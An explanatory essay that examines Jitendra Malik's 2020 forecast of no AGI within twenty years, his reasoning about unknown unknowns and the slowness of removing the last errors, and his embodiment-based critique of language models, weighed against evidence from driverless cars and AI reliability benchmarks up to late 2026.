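# Jitendra Malik on AGI timelines: forecasts, reasons and record since 2020

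## Who Malik is and what Malik predicted in 2020

Jitendra Malik is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, and a senior figure in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that gets computers to interpret images. He has publicly doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. AGI here means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Speakers differ on whether physical skills count as well, which matters for Malik because he works on robots. The term is loose in other ways too. Fortune (2025) explains it as "human-or-better intelligence", while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in remarks reported in Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), dismisses the idea of a human-level threshold, arguing that AI systems will be extremely weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands.

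Malik received his doctorate from Stanford in 1985 and joined Berkeley in 1986, according to Infosys Prize's *Prof. Jitendra Malik*. GESDA's *Jitendra Malik* credits his group with several well-known algorithms. The most relevant to his forecast is R-CNN, a 2014 program that finds and labels the objects in a picture. R-CNN uses a neural network, a program of many simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections. The group first trained the network on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. They then tuned it on PASCAL, a smaller dataset that served as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare AI systems.

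Large language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, are trained in much the same way. They learn to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, and developers then adapt them to particular uses. In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, a short text from 2021, Malik describes R-CNN as a pioneer of this approach and says he likes the core idea. He had therefore worked with the kind of methods he doubted.

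His work has since moved towards robots. By March 2025 he was vice-president of robotics research at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, according to HKU Engineering's *William Mong Distinguished Lecture* (2025).

### The forecast of July 2020

Malik made the forecast in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which LFP Library's *Jitendra Malik* (2020) dates to 21 July 2020. In the transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jitendra Malik*, the two talk for nearly an hour and a half, mostly about vision, before AGI comes up. Fridman asked whether "we will ever build a system of human level or superhuman level intelligence", and whether this was within reach. He added that Alan Turing had thought it possible by 2000.

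Malik said that people could do this in principle, at some time, but he answered no to whether they would do it "in the next 20 years or whatever". He immediately added that this was "a wild guess".

Fridman had asked about "ever", and Malik chose the twenty-year horizon himself. His "or whatever" suggests that he picked a round number without any particular calculation.

Twenty years from the date of the episode is July 2040. A little under a third of that time had passed by December 2026, so Malik's forecast is still open. It will be wrong if AGI arrives before the deadline, and it can't be confirmed until then.

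The answer also leaves out most of the details needed to score it. Malik gave no probability, and someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 40% can say "no" as honestly as someone who puts it at 1%. He gave no date of arrival either, so 2041 and 2400 fit his words equally well. He also did not say what would count as AGI. Turing's 1950 prediction concerned a machine that could pass for a person in a short typed conversation, and a program that only converses might meet that standard. A robotics researcher could reasonably want a machine that can also clear a table. Readers could therefore disagree about whether the same system settles the forecast.

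This appears to be the only dated estimate of AGI that Malik has given in public, before or since. Most of the record is spoken, so another could exist in some talk or podcast, but several occasions that might have produced a date did not:

- Around May 2017 he gave a keynote at the Embedded Vision Summit, an industry conference. The account in Cadence's *Deep Understanding, Not Just Deep Vision* has him joking that he should retire, since programs could now pick out the people and objects in a photograph. It also says where machines were furthest from people (a child can learn what a zebra is from one example, where a program needs thousands). It contains no forecast for AGI.
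- His 2021 text on foundation models gives no date.
- Pansari (2023), in *Grounding Language Models in the Physical World*, summarises an episode of the podcast *The Robot Brains* in which Malik talked about language models and robots, and reports no timeline.
- The Hong Kong lecture of March 2025 had a "when" in its title. The abstract, in HKU Engineering's *When will we have intelligent robots?* (2025), sets conditions instead of a year: robots must walk, find their way and handle objects reliably enough in widely varying surroundings.

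### Known and unknown unknowns

In the July 2020 interview, Malik gave a reason for guessing, based on former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld's distinction between known unknowns (things we know we do not know) and unknown unknowns (things we do not know we do not know). Malik said vision and robotics have known unknowns, because he had a sense of where the field needed to go and which problems stood in the way. He said natural language understanding and high-level cognition have unknown unknowns as well, which made it "very difficult to put any kind of a time frame" on them.

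His examples from earlier in the same conversation illustrate known unknowns. One was understanding long videos. Programs could already say, with moderate accuracy, whether a person in a short clip was sitting, standing or catching a ball, and Malik expected the accuracy to improve slowly each year. They could not follow people through a longer scene, work out what they wanted or predict what they would do next. Another was seeing in three dimensions. One family of techniques reconstructs a scene from several photographs and fails completely if there is only one. A second family guesses depth from a single photograph, but it learns from ready-made 3D computer models of objects, which children are not given. Malik wanted a system that would learn the shapes of things by moving among them, so that after seeing many chairs from many sides it could guess the shape of a new one from a single view.

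These problems are hard, but a forecaster can list them, estimate roughly how long each will take, and add up the times for those that must be solved in sequence. The total may be badly wrong, and Malik thinks people usually set it too low because early success comes so easily (he calls this the fallacy of the successful first step). If the list is incomplete, though, the forecaster can't calculate a total. A missing item could take fifty years. There may also be no missing item, or a single discovery may solve several at once.

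This is a good argument for not naming a date, but much less clearly an argument for "no". Unknown obstacles could take more or less time to overcome than expected, and someone who cannot put any time frame on language and cognition is not well placed to rule out the next twenty years.

Malik did not spell this out, but his argument can be repaired if AGI has to see and act in the physical world as well as people do. The known problems of vision and robotics might then take longer than twenty years by themselves, and the unknown problems in language could only add to the wait. His "no" would rest on the part of the field he knows best. But if AGI covers only intellectual tasks, his forecast rests almost entirely on the areas where he said estimates were hardest, so the missing definition of AGI is a more serious gap than it first appears.

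Fridman asked whether some of the unknown unknowns might be breakthroughs that make the job much easier, and Malik thought that was possible. Language later produced a large surprise of this kind. The Simons Institute's *The Move Toward AGI* (2025), a panel discussion, was about why large language models had surprised even researchers in the field. Malik had correctly identified language as the area where forecasts were least reliable. Its faster-than-expected progress gives some support to his classification but does not support his "no".

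### From computing power to learning methods

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Malik recalled that he used to say human-like intelligence was hard to build because computers lacked the computing power of the human brain. Neurons are much slower than transistors, which switch in about a nanosecond, but the brain has a great many neurons, and they are far more densely connected than transistors in silicon.

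By July 2020 Malik no longer thought computing power was the obstacle. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had estimated in the 1990s how much computing power it would take to match a brain, and said that with the latest graphics processors "we may be there today". He added that the processors compute very differently from the brain and use far more energy. Fridman thought this inefficiency would need solving before anyone could build large systems for the real world.

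The remaining problem was learning. Malik saw no obstacle in principle to neural networks accumulating the kind of knowledge people have, but he said the learning techniques "would need to evolve significantly". He was referring to supervised learning, in which a system receives many pairs (x, y), such as a photograph and its correct label, and learns a function from x to y. He said developmental psychologists find that this is a very small part of how children learn. A child who picks up an object and turns it over sees it from many sides, and knows what caused each new view because the child made the movement. In effect, the child arranges its own training data and can run small experiments to get more.

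Malik could consistently stay pessimistic after his reason changed, because a fast enough computer may be necessary for human-level AI without being anywhere near sufficient. A critic might object that if a lack of computing power was what kept human-level AI far off, its arrival should have brought the date closer. But Malik gave no earlier date, so nobody can check whether his expectations moved. The change did make forecasting harder, I think at least as much for optimists as for Malik, because computing power grows along a curve that can be extrapolated, and there is no such curve for the discovery of better ways to learn.

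### Surprise at deep learning, and the record of slow progress

Malik had already underestimated deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. He told Fridman that its effectiveness had "very positively surprised" him and that he would not have believed it in 2010. In the 2017 keynote, as Cadence reports it, he said he had thought neural networks were over-hyped in 2010 and that conferences used to invite him to argue against them. When the evidence came in, he said, "like Keynes, I changed my belief".

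His doubts had a mathematical basis. Training a network means searching for the connection strengths w that minimize its total error L(w). The usual method, gradient descent, takes repeated small steps downhill by replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. If L is convex, shaped like a single bowl, suitably small steps lead towards the lowest error. The error surface of a deep network is not convex, and theory gave no assurance that the search wouldn't get stuck where the error was still high. To Malik's surprise, gradient descent worked in practice on a wide range of problems and starting points.

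But Malik said that for most of the history of AI, progress had been slower than researchers expected. One of many examples is the 1966 proposal by Seymour Papert of MIT that Fridman had opened the interview with. It gave students a single summer for vision tasks that researchers were still working on in 2020.

But how far the "slower than expected" pattern supports a "no" for twenty years depends on whose expectations we start from, and these varied enormously. The roboticist Rodney Brooks cites a survey at a 2018 conference in which 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within 5 to 10 years, between 2023 and 2028. If they were too optimistic by a factor of two, the wait would be 10 to 20 years, ending between 2028 and 2038, still inside Malik's window. A factor of three would give a range of 2033 to 2048, which would start inside the window and end after it. Brooks also cites a survey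 of 18 people in a book by the writer Martin Ford, in which the average answer was about 2099. That average supports Malik's "no" without any correction for optimism.

The record of slow progress is mainly a record of enthusiasts being wrong, and it is little guide to how sceptics have done. In the one earlier case that Malik described, his own view of neural networks in 2010, the sceptic was wrong. By his account, the people who did know that the networks worked were those "totally immersed in the lore and the black magic". That is a reason to listen to the people closest to a method, though they may have other reasons for optimism. Fortune reports that many researchers regard the short timelines of AI company leaders as marketing spin. Malik's one misjudgement is also weak evidence about him as a forecaster. The historical pattern justifies discounting the most hopeful dates, but it does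 not justify a flat "no" until 2040.

### Fears of AGI and harms from existing AI

Malik was much firmer about other people's forecasts than about his own. A few minutes after calling his answer a wild guess, he described fears of AGI in 10 or 20 years as "really unwarranted", because they rested on "completely unrealistic models" of how fast the field would move. These remarks are somewhat at odds. Perhaps he meant only to reject the reasoning behind short timelines, which he could do without having a better timeline to offer. But if his answer of "no" was a wild guess, the opposite answer was not absurd, and even a modest chance of AGI within twenty years could justify some preparation.

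"I think we need to be worried about AI today", Malik told Fridman, pointing to systems that were already helping to diagnose patients and select job applicants. For example, a diagnostic program might draw its statistics from American men in their thirties and forties, and a doctor might apply them to a very different patient. Malik wanted such a program to give error bounds, because the choice of treatment could depend on them.

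Malik saw safety as a continuous engineering duty, in contrast to something that would "suddenly happen on some day in 2079" and for which he would need "some clever trick". He used the year as a figure of speech, not as a forecast for AGI. Fridman replied that people worry about AGI because of its scale, but he largely agreed with Malik and cited the recommendation systems of YouTube and Twitter as an example of harm already occurring at scale.

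Present harms are a reason to work on present systems whether AGI is near or far, but they don't indicate when it will arrive. Malik's example was the Uber self-driving car that had killed a pedestrian in Arizona, a death he attributed to "a very dumb intelligence".

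## Why Malik expects the last errors to take longest

The fallacy of the successful first step is to expect the rest of a problem to go as quickly as the start. Malik illustrated it on the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2020 with round figures for computer vision problems. Getting 50% of a solution may take one minute, 90% can take a day, and 99% may take five years, while 99.99% may be "not in your lifetime".

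The pattern is clearer if we look at the errors that remain:

| Share solved | Errors remaining | Time needed | Time compared with the row above | Errors compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 minute | – | – |
| 90% | 10% | 1 day | 1,440 times as long | one fifth |
| 99% | 1% | 5 years | about 1,826 times as long | one tenth |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | perhaps more than a lifetime | not stated | one hundredth |

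Malik offered these numbers as an illustration, not as measurements, and they give absurd results if taken literally. If every tenfold cut in errors multiplied the time by 1,826, the two further cuts from 1% to 0.01% would take nearly 17 million years. "Not in your lifetime" is consistent with that, but also with 60 years, which is only 12 times as long as five. The numbers illustrate that progress slows down, but we can't use them to work out by how much.

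Malik thinks people fall for the fallacy because they can feel how hard it is to prove a theorem or play chess, but most of the work of vision happens outside their awareness, so vision seems as if it should be easy to program. He excused the early researchers, who thought all of AI would be easy, but said the mistake is "much less excusable" today.

This explains why people underestimate vision, but not why the last part of the work should be the slowest. His driving examples suggest that it is slow because the remaining errors come from many different rare situations. A simple model (not Malik's) shows how that could work. Suppose the kth most common kind of situation has a frequency proportional to 1/k², and a program handles a kind of situation correctly only if its training included an example. After n examples, its training will usually have included the kinds that occur more often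 than about once in n. The rarer kinds together make up a share of driving roughly proportional to 1/√n. Cutting the errors tenfold then takes about 100 times as many examples, and getting from 1% to 0.01% takes about 10,000 times as many.

The exact numbers depend on the frequencies I assumed. The model also counts examples, not years, and a company with twice as many cars on the road collects examples twice as fast.

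### Why the last errors matter more in some tasks

Malik contrasted driving with image search. If Google returns a few wrong pictures, nobody gets hurt, so a program can be useful long before it reaches 99% accuracy. But a driving mistake at 60 miles per hour can kill someone. Early success is therefore a poor guide to when a car can do without a driver, even though it is a fair guide to when image search will be useful.

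Long tasks also need high reliability, even if no single mistake is dangerous. In an invented example, again not Malik's, a task has 100 independent steps that must all succeed. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of finishing. At 99.99% per step, an improvement of less than one percentage point, the chance is about 99%.

The example assumes that mistakes can't be corrected. A programmer who runs a test, sees it fail and fixes the code can finish a long task despite many mistakes, but a driver can't undo a collision.

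### The skateboarder and the teenage driver

In the same interview, Malik called himself "a pessimist on fully autonomous driving in the near future". He expected perhaps 0.01% of cases to need quite sophisticated reasoning. He described freeway driving as "quite a solvable problem", with demonstrations going back to work in Munich in the 1980s. The challenge was to make a car drive itself "under all kinds of driving conditions". Fridman thought even freeway driving was harder than Malik suggested, because a car with no human ready to take over has to deal with every rare case itself.

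Malik's main example came from his own Tesla, which had responded wrongly to a skateboarder. He thought the car had failed to predict what the skateboarder would do, since skateboarders do not move like ordinary pedestrians. This is one anecdote about a car with a human driver, and Malik said that the system might no longer make that mistake in six months and that enough data on skateboarders could in principle solve the problem. But he complained that computer vision systems need "far, far more data than humans do" to learn the same thing.

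Malik compared the vision systems of 2020, which mostly started from a blank slate, with a 16-year-old in a driving class. He argued that teenagers learn to drive quickly because they are already "visual geniuses". They know that the world is three-dimensional, that one object can hide another, and roughly how people and things move. He thought they had probably learned most of this by the age of two. The class only has to teach them to steer and brake smoothly and to recognise typical traffic. Later they can cope with a skateboarder, or with junk falling out of a truck, although neither came up in the class.

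If Malik is right about teenagers, the last errors are slow to remove only for systems that must be trained on each kind of situation, like the program in the simple model above. A learner with good general knowledge doesn't need this and could learn to handle the rare cases much faster. The two-stage training of Malik's own R-CNN was a modest version of this approach.

### Driverless cars since 2020

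Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. That brought its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

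By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 3 instead of about 50), and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury (about 156 instead of 863).

These are the company's own calculations, but they use crash reports that federal rules require and methods from peer-reviewed papers. The human crash rates come from police records, and Waymo raises the rates for injury crashes to account for unreported ones. The human rates exclude freeways, and the cities covered have no significant snow. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reaches the same broad conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It also points out that companies have to report crashes but not miles driven,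 which makes it hard to calculate comparable rates across the industry.

Whether Waymo's record is better than 99.99% depends on what we count. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have an injury crash about once every 256,000 miles, so they complete more than 99.999% of their miles without one, and Waymo's cars have such crashes even less often. But by Hubbard's account, Waymo's remote staff assisted cars in California 161,824 times from July to September 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. By that measure, the cars drive about 99.5% of their miles without help.

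Some of those stops may be the odd situations Malik had in mind, though the state data do not include the reasons for them. If so, Waymo has found a way around part of the problem he described. When a car can stop safely and ask a person for help, what would have been a dangerous error becomes a delay. That makes driving a little more like image search, where errors are less dangerous.

Malik never said how long "the near future" was. If he meant cars without drivers in ordinary city traffic, he was too pessimistic, since they were operating within six years. If he meant driving in all conditions, which is how he described the challenge at the time, Waymo has not achieved it. It chooses where to operate, and in 2026 it stopped using freeways for more than two months. The pause could have had many causes, but it affected freeway driving, which Malik had thought the most solvable part, so it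 gives some support to Fridman.

The longer history of self-driving cars is a better example of the fallacy than the last six years are. About 40 years passed between the freeway demonstrations in Munich and Waymo's current service. Anyone who saw a car steer itself in the 1980s and expected driverless taxis soon afterwards would have made the mistake Malik describes.

### Reliability on easy questions

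Malik means his argument to apply far beyond driving. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading AI models can answer easy questions correctly every time. For one question, a model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The team started from questions that people found easy but that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June 2026. The final 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

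On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. A stricter score counts a family of four questions only if the model answers each one correctly on all four attempts, 16 answers in all (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On that score, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 got 18.6%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% on a single try to 92.4%.

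If mistakes were independent, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. Astra's 92.4% is much higher, which means that its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions and it is very dependable on the rest. This resembles Malik's account of driving, in which a small share of awkward cases causes most of the trouble. It also means that the example of 100 independent steps is too pessimistic about tasks made up of steps a model handles well.

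The exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the team looked for questions that models had failed. Human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, below the best models, though that figure does not measure how people would do if they had to be right 16 times.

Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Other tests from November 2026 also find large gaps in vision:

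- On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic visual abilities, accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and the best score for recognising text was 45.3%.
- In *TuringSpace* (2026), models had to solve interactive puzzles of the kind websites use to keep out bots. Misreading the picture caused 57.1% of the failures, and misjudged depth was the leading cause for every model. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts.
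- *FlowBench* (2026) points the other way. On questions that depend on judging distances, GPT-6 Astra was right 85.6% of the time and people 71.3%, although they answered different sets of questions.

In 2020 Malik listed seeing in three dimensions among the known problems of vision, and the trouble with depth suggests he was right to include it. But a model that fails a quarter of its attempts has more than the last few errors left to remove, so the vision results are better evidence that computer vision is hard than that the last errors take longest.

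### Longer tasks at 50% and 80% success

The nonprofit METR measures how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable at it. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to each model's results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time.

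*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability but only 25 minutes at 80%. Requiring the higher reliability therefore cut the task length by a factor of about 5.5.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about nine months after reaching 50%, if the gap between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons is typical.

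On this kind of work, reliability is improving much faster than Malik estimated. If a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, doubling its horizon requires halving its failure rate. Going from 99% to 99.99% reliability per step requires cutting failures by a factor of 100, which takes between six and seven doublings, or roughly two years at the current pace. Malik estimated that the same improvement would take perhaps more than a lifetime.

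I would not put much weight on the two-year figure. The assumption behind it is wrong in detail. METR found that, on tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. The time scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's horizon of 25 minutes falls within this range, where a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon considerably.

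More importantly, 80% reliability is far from the point where only the last errors remain. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. It expects a similar trend at higher reliability, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If Malik is right, progress there will be slower. Nobody has the measurements to settle this, and such measurements would mainly cover software, where a model can often check its own work.

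Models do much worse on work that a computer can't check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

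Andrej Karpathy, who was working on Tesla's self-driving software when Malik discussed it in 2020, made a similar prediction. In October 2025 he said it would take about a decade to build AI that could work like an employee (Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy*). But he based this on abilities that AI lacked, such as remembering what someone has told it, rather than on a last fraction of errors. The same goes for METR's test designs. If none of these designs is useful, the models have not yet taken a successful first step, and Malik's fallacy does not help estimate how long the rest will take.

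## What Malik said about language models before and after ChatGPT

In August 2021 Stanford University opened a research centre for what it called foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Most were language models. Malik said at the centre's first workshop that month, "These models are castles in the air. They have no foundations whatsoever" (Marcus and Davis, *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, 2021).

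Percy Liang, the centre's director, defended the name in Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021). He said it reflected how incomplete the models were ("it's just the foundation, it's not the entire house") and admitted that the foundations were shaky. Both men thought the models lacked something, but Malik's objection was that they had no grounding.

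### The written argument of October 2021

Malik was more careful in the response he wrote that October. He called language models "very useful" for translation and speech recognition, but he questioned the stronger claim that they could serve as a template for all AI research. He acknowledged that the Stanford group might not have meant to claim this.

Malik objected that language models had so far shown their power only in "narrow" settings. He listed several important components of "wide" AI: perception, interaction, acting in a physical world, commonsense physics, an understanding of other minds, and language tied to that world. He considered an approach that neglected many of them "unlikely" to succeed. This is a softer claim than "castles in the air" suggests. Malik did not say that any single component was indispensable, and he did not think AI had to copy a baby's development step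 by step.

Malik also complained that, in his more than forty years in AI, the field had over-invested in whatever paradigm was current and overlooked big ideas in neglected areas. He thought it made sense for Google, Facebook and Microsoft to invest in language models, but he wanted universities to try many different approaches, because nobody knew where the next AlexNet would come from. AlexNet was the 2012 neural network whose success at recognising images set off the deep learning boom. The example is slightly awkward because Malik himself had doubted neural networks. Still, the later success of language models does not refute his advice, because he had not discouraged companies from pursuing them.

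### What babies learn by moving

Malik subscribes to the embodiment hypothesis, a view in cognitive science that underlies his list of components. He quoted Smith and Gasser, who wrote in *The Development of Embodied Cognition* that intelligence "emerges in the interaction of an agent with an environment" as a result of sensing and moving. They argue that starting as a baby in a physical, social and linguistic world is crucial to humans' flexible and inventive intelligence.

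Two of the experiments they describe make the idea concrete:

- Researchers showed nine-month-old babies a toy under a transparent box that was open on one side. The babies reached straight for the toy and hit the wall of the box, though they did better when the box was opaque. Another team gave eight-month-olds transparent buckets to play with at home. At nine months these babies quickly found the opening, because touch had taught them what a solid transparent surface looks like.
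- Babies of eight to ten months often search for a toy where they found it before, even after watching someone hide it in a new place. They stop making this mistake when they begin to move around by themselves. Researchers got babies past it sooner by putting them in infant walkers three or four months before they would normally have started to move about.

Malik had drawn on the same paper in July 2020. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a child playing with a ball feels and sees it at the same time, so the child can use each sense to check the other without a parent supplying a label. He said this was common wisdom among child development researchers, but not among people in computer vision and AI.

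The experiments are good evidence that movement teaches babies about objects and space, but weaker evidence that babies couldn't learn this any other way. Smith and Gasser themselves report that blind children develop comparable spatial concepts through their other senses. But blind children can still touch things and move around, and no child has grown up on text alone, so developmental psychology provides no direct evidence of what a text-only learner would lack.

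### Stanford's reply

Rishi Bommasani and Liang answered the critics in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021). They quoted Malik's list and agreed that everything on it involves grounding. For Malik the important kind is sensorimotor grounding, tying words and concepts to experience gained by perceiving and acting in the world. But Bommasani and Liang said foundation models "can (and increasingly should) be grounded", and pointed out that language models are only one type of foundation model. CLIP had learned from images paired with text, and MERLOT from YouTube videos and transcripts of their speech. PIGLeT combined a language model with a neural network that models how physical things behave. Bommasani and Liang also denied that foundation models alone were the foundation of AI.

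This settles most of the dispute over the name, since neither side believed the strong claim, but only part of the dispute over grounding. CLIP and MERLOT learn from photographs and videos that other people took, while the babies with the buckets learned by handling things and seeing what happened. Pictures and video supply the sensory half of sensorimotor grounding, but according to the embodiment hypothesis, the motor half matters too.

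### The lecture of March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Six days later Malik gave a public lecture at Berkeley called "The sensorimotor road to artificial intelligence". The lecture opened a series in which John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the main architect of ChatGPT, was also due to speak.

In Berkeley Talks' *Jitendra Malik on the sensorimotor road to artificial intelligence* (2023), Malik called AI a "very, very hot topic" and then began with animals that lived about 550 million years ago. He said the first animals that could move had an advantage because they could look for food in different places, but they had to perceive where to go. He quoted the psychologist James Gibson's slogan, "We see in order to move and we move in order to see."

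Malik had made a fuller version of this argument in 2020, when Fridman asked whether vision or language was more fundamental. He said vision was "the parent". Our ancestors began to walk upright, which freed their hands to handle objects and make tools, and their brains grew. He thought language probably came after that. All human languages can express space and time, and he argued that those notions must have come from perception and action.

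### A robot that trains its own vision

In the Berkeley lecture, Malik illustrated his alternative with a four-legged robot that learned to see stairs. Loquercio, Kumar and Malik (2022), in *Learning Visual Locomotion with Cross-Modal Supervision*, had described it in the same month that ChatGPT came out. The method works as follows:

1. The team first trained the robot to walk blind, in simulation. On real stairs it was clumsy and tapped a step more than once before climbing it.
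2. When a foot lands on a step, the robot can work out the height of the step from the angles of its own joints.
3. The robot's camera saw the same step a moment earlier. The team paired the earlier images with the later measurement and trained a neural network to predict the measurement from the images.
4. With these predictions the robot could adjust its stride in advance. It fell less often, so it walked further and collected better data for the next round of training.

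Malik gave the delay as 1.5 seconds. The network f learns to make f(x(t)) as close as possible to h(t + 1.5), where x(t) is the camera image at time t and h(t) is the height that the joints measure. This is still supervised learning, but the correct answers come from the robot's body, much as they come from a child's hands when the child turns an object over.

Loquercio and colleagues tested the robot five times on each of four staircases. The blind version succeeded about half the time. After 26 minutes of walking data, the version with vision climbed all four without a failure. It succeeded on 80% of new staircases and on 60% of slopes. When the team rotated the camera, shifting its view, the robot adapted after 80 seconds of new experience.

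The 26 minutes cover only the vision training. Learning to walk had taken more than 500 million steps of computer simulation, so the robot did not learn the whole skill as efficiently as a toddler does. Twenty successes in a row also don't show that it can climb stairs reliably, since a robot that falls on one climb in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12% of the time. The experiment is convincing evidence that a body can produce its own training data for a physical skill, but it has little bearing on whether a machine needs a body to understand a contract.

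### Moravec's paradox and the shortage of robot data

On 6 April 2023 Malik lectured at Purdue University. In his abstract, published in Purdue's *PEDLS Jitendra Malik* (2023), he credited deep learning with "remarkable breakthroughs" in language, vision and other fields, but called robotics "much more challenging". He wrote that robots had no existing store of behaviour to draw on, so a robot had to learn by trial and error in its own body. Later that day he sat on a panel about whether vision and robotics were open to "ChatGPTification". Purdue's announcement lists the panel's questions but not Malik's answers.

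The shortage of data and the lack of grounding both make robots harder to build than chatbots, but they are different problems. A company can work on the data shortage by running many robots and recording what they do. A forecaster can also measure it by counting hours of robot data. If language models lack grounding, more text won't help.

Malik returned to the subject on 17 August 2023, in an episode of *The Robot Brains* subtitled "Building AI from the ground-up, sensorimotor before language". Pansari, a listener, paraphrased the conversation, beginning with Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. In Pansari's account, language models continued the pattern. They did well on competitive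 exams, but their progress had not solved walking or other motor skills.

This strikes people as a paradox because, as Malik said in 2020, vision is unconscious and so seems easy, though a very large part of the brain's cortex is devoted to it. Evolution is the usual explanation for the difficulty itself. Pansari's summary compares evolution to a 24-hour day in which language takes up only the last two or three minutes, and concludes that those minutes can't account for all of intelligence. If the day starts with the first moving animals, each minute stands for about 380,000 years, so language would be roughly a million years old.

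The comparison gives a plausible order of difficulty. Chess would occupy a fraction of the last second, and computers mastered it long before they could hold a conversation. But the comparison doesn't show how long the gaps between advances will be. Evolution worked without engineers, so the 550 million years it took to get from simple movement to people don't show whether robots will need five more years or fifty. Moravec's paradox therefore can't justify answering "no" for any particular twenty-year period.

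### What changed after ChatGPT

Malik changed his view of which area of AI is hardest. In July 2020 he told Fridman that he wanted to test intelligence with a list of about ten tasks rather than a single test. The tasks included handling objects, navigation, understanding scenes and answering arbitrary questions about a novel. He said that of vision, robotics and language, language "will be the hardest nut to crack". By April 2023 he was listing language among the breakthroughs and calling robotics much harder.

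The two remarks don't directly contradict each other, because in 2020 he was discussing deep understanding of language, while the Purdue abstract commented generally on progress in several fields. He may still have believed in 2023 that machines were far from understanding a novel as people do. But his emphasis had clearly moved from language to physical skill, which also fits Moravec's paradox better than his 2020 ranking did.

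In 2021, before ChatGPT came out, Malik had already written that language models were useful. His description of them as "narrow" has aged badly. A model that can pass exams in many subjects is not narrow in the way a chess program is, and by late 2026 the best models could finish software tasks that take a person about a week. Malik could reply that this is still narrow compared with perceiving and acting in the world. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but if "wide" AI needs a body by definition, language models without one will count as narrow however capable they become.

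His preferred order of learning stayed the same. In Pansari's summary, a robot should first learn about the world through its senses and movements, then learn basic words for what it has encountered, and then the rest of language from there. Children already have this kind of base when they start school at about five and begin to learn from books.

The published summaries of Malik's 2023 appearances include no date or probability for AGI, so his "no" of July 2020 still stands as far as the record shows.

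Malik could have kept that answer and still become much less confident in it. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI by 2040 requires both language and physical skill, and that someone in 2020 gave each a 30% chance, independently of the other, so the chance of both was 9%. If language then looks certain, the chance of both rises to 30%. The probability has more than tripled, but the best answer to "will it happen?" is still "no". Because Malik never gave a probability, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT changed his confidence in this way.

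### Can text and images stand in for experience?

The strongest reply to Malik is that language models learn from text written by people with bodies, whose experience shaped the words. Smith and Gasser themselves give this reply some support, since they describe each unit of meaning in a language as a generalisation over sensory, motor and cognitive experiences. A model might recover much of that structure from text without having the experiences.

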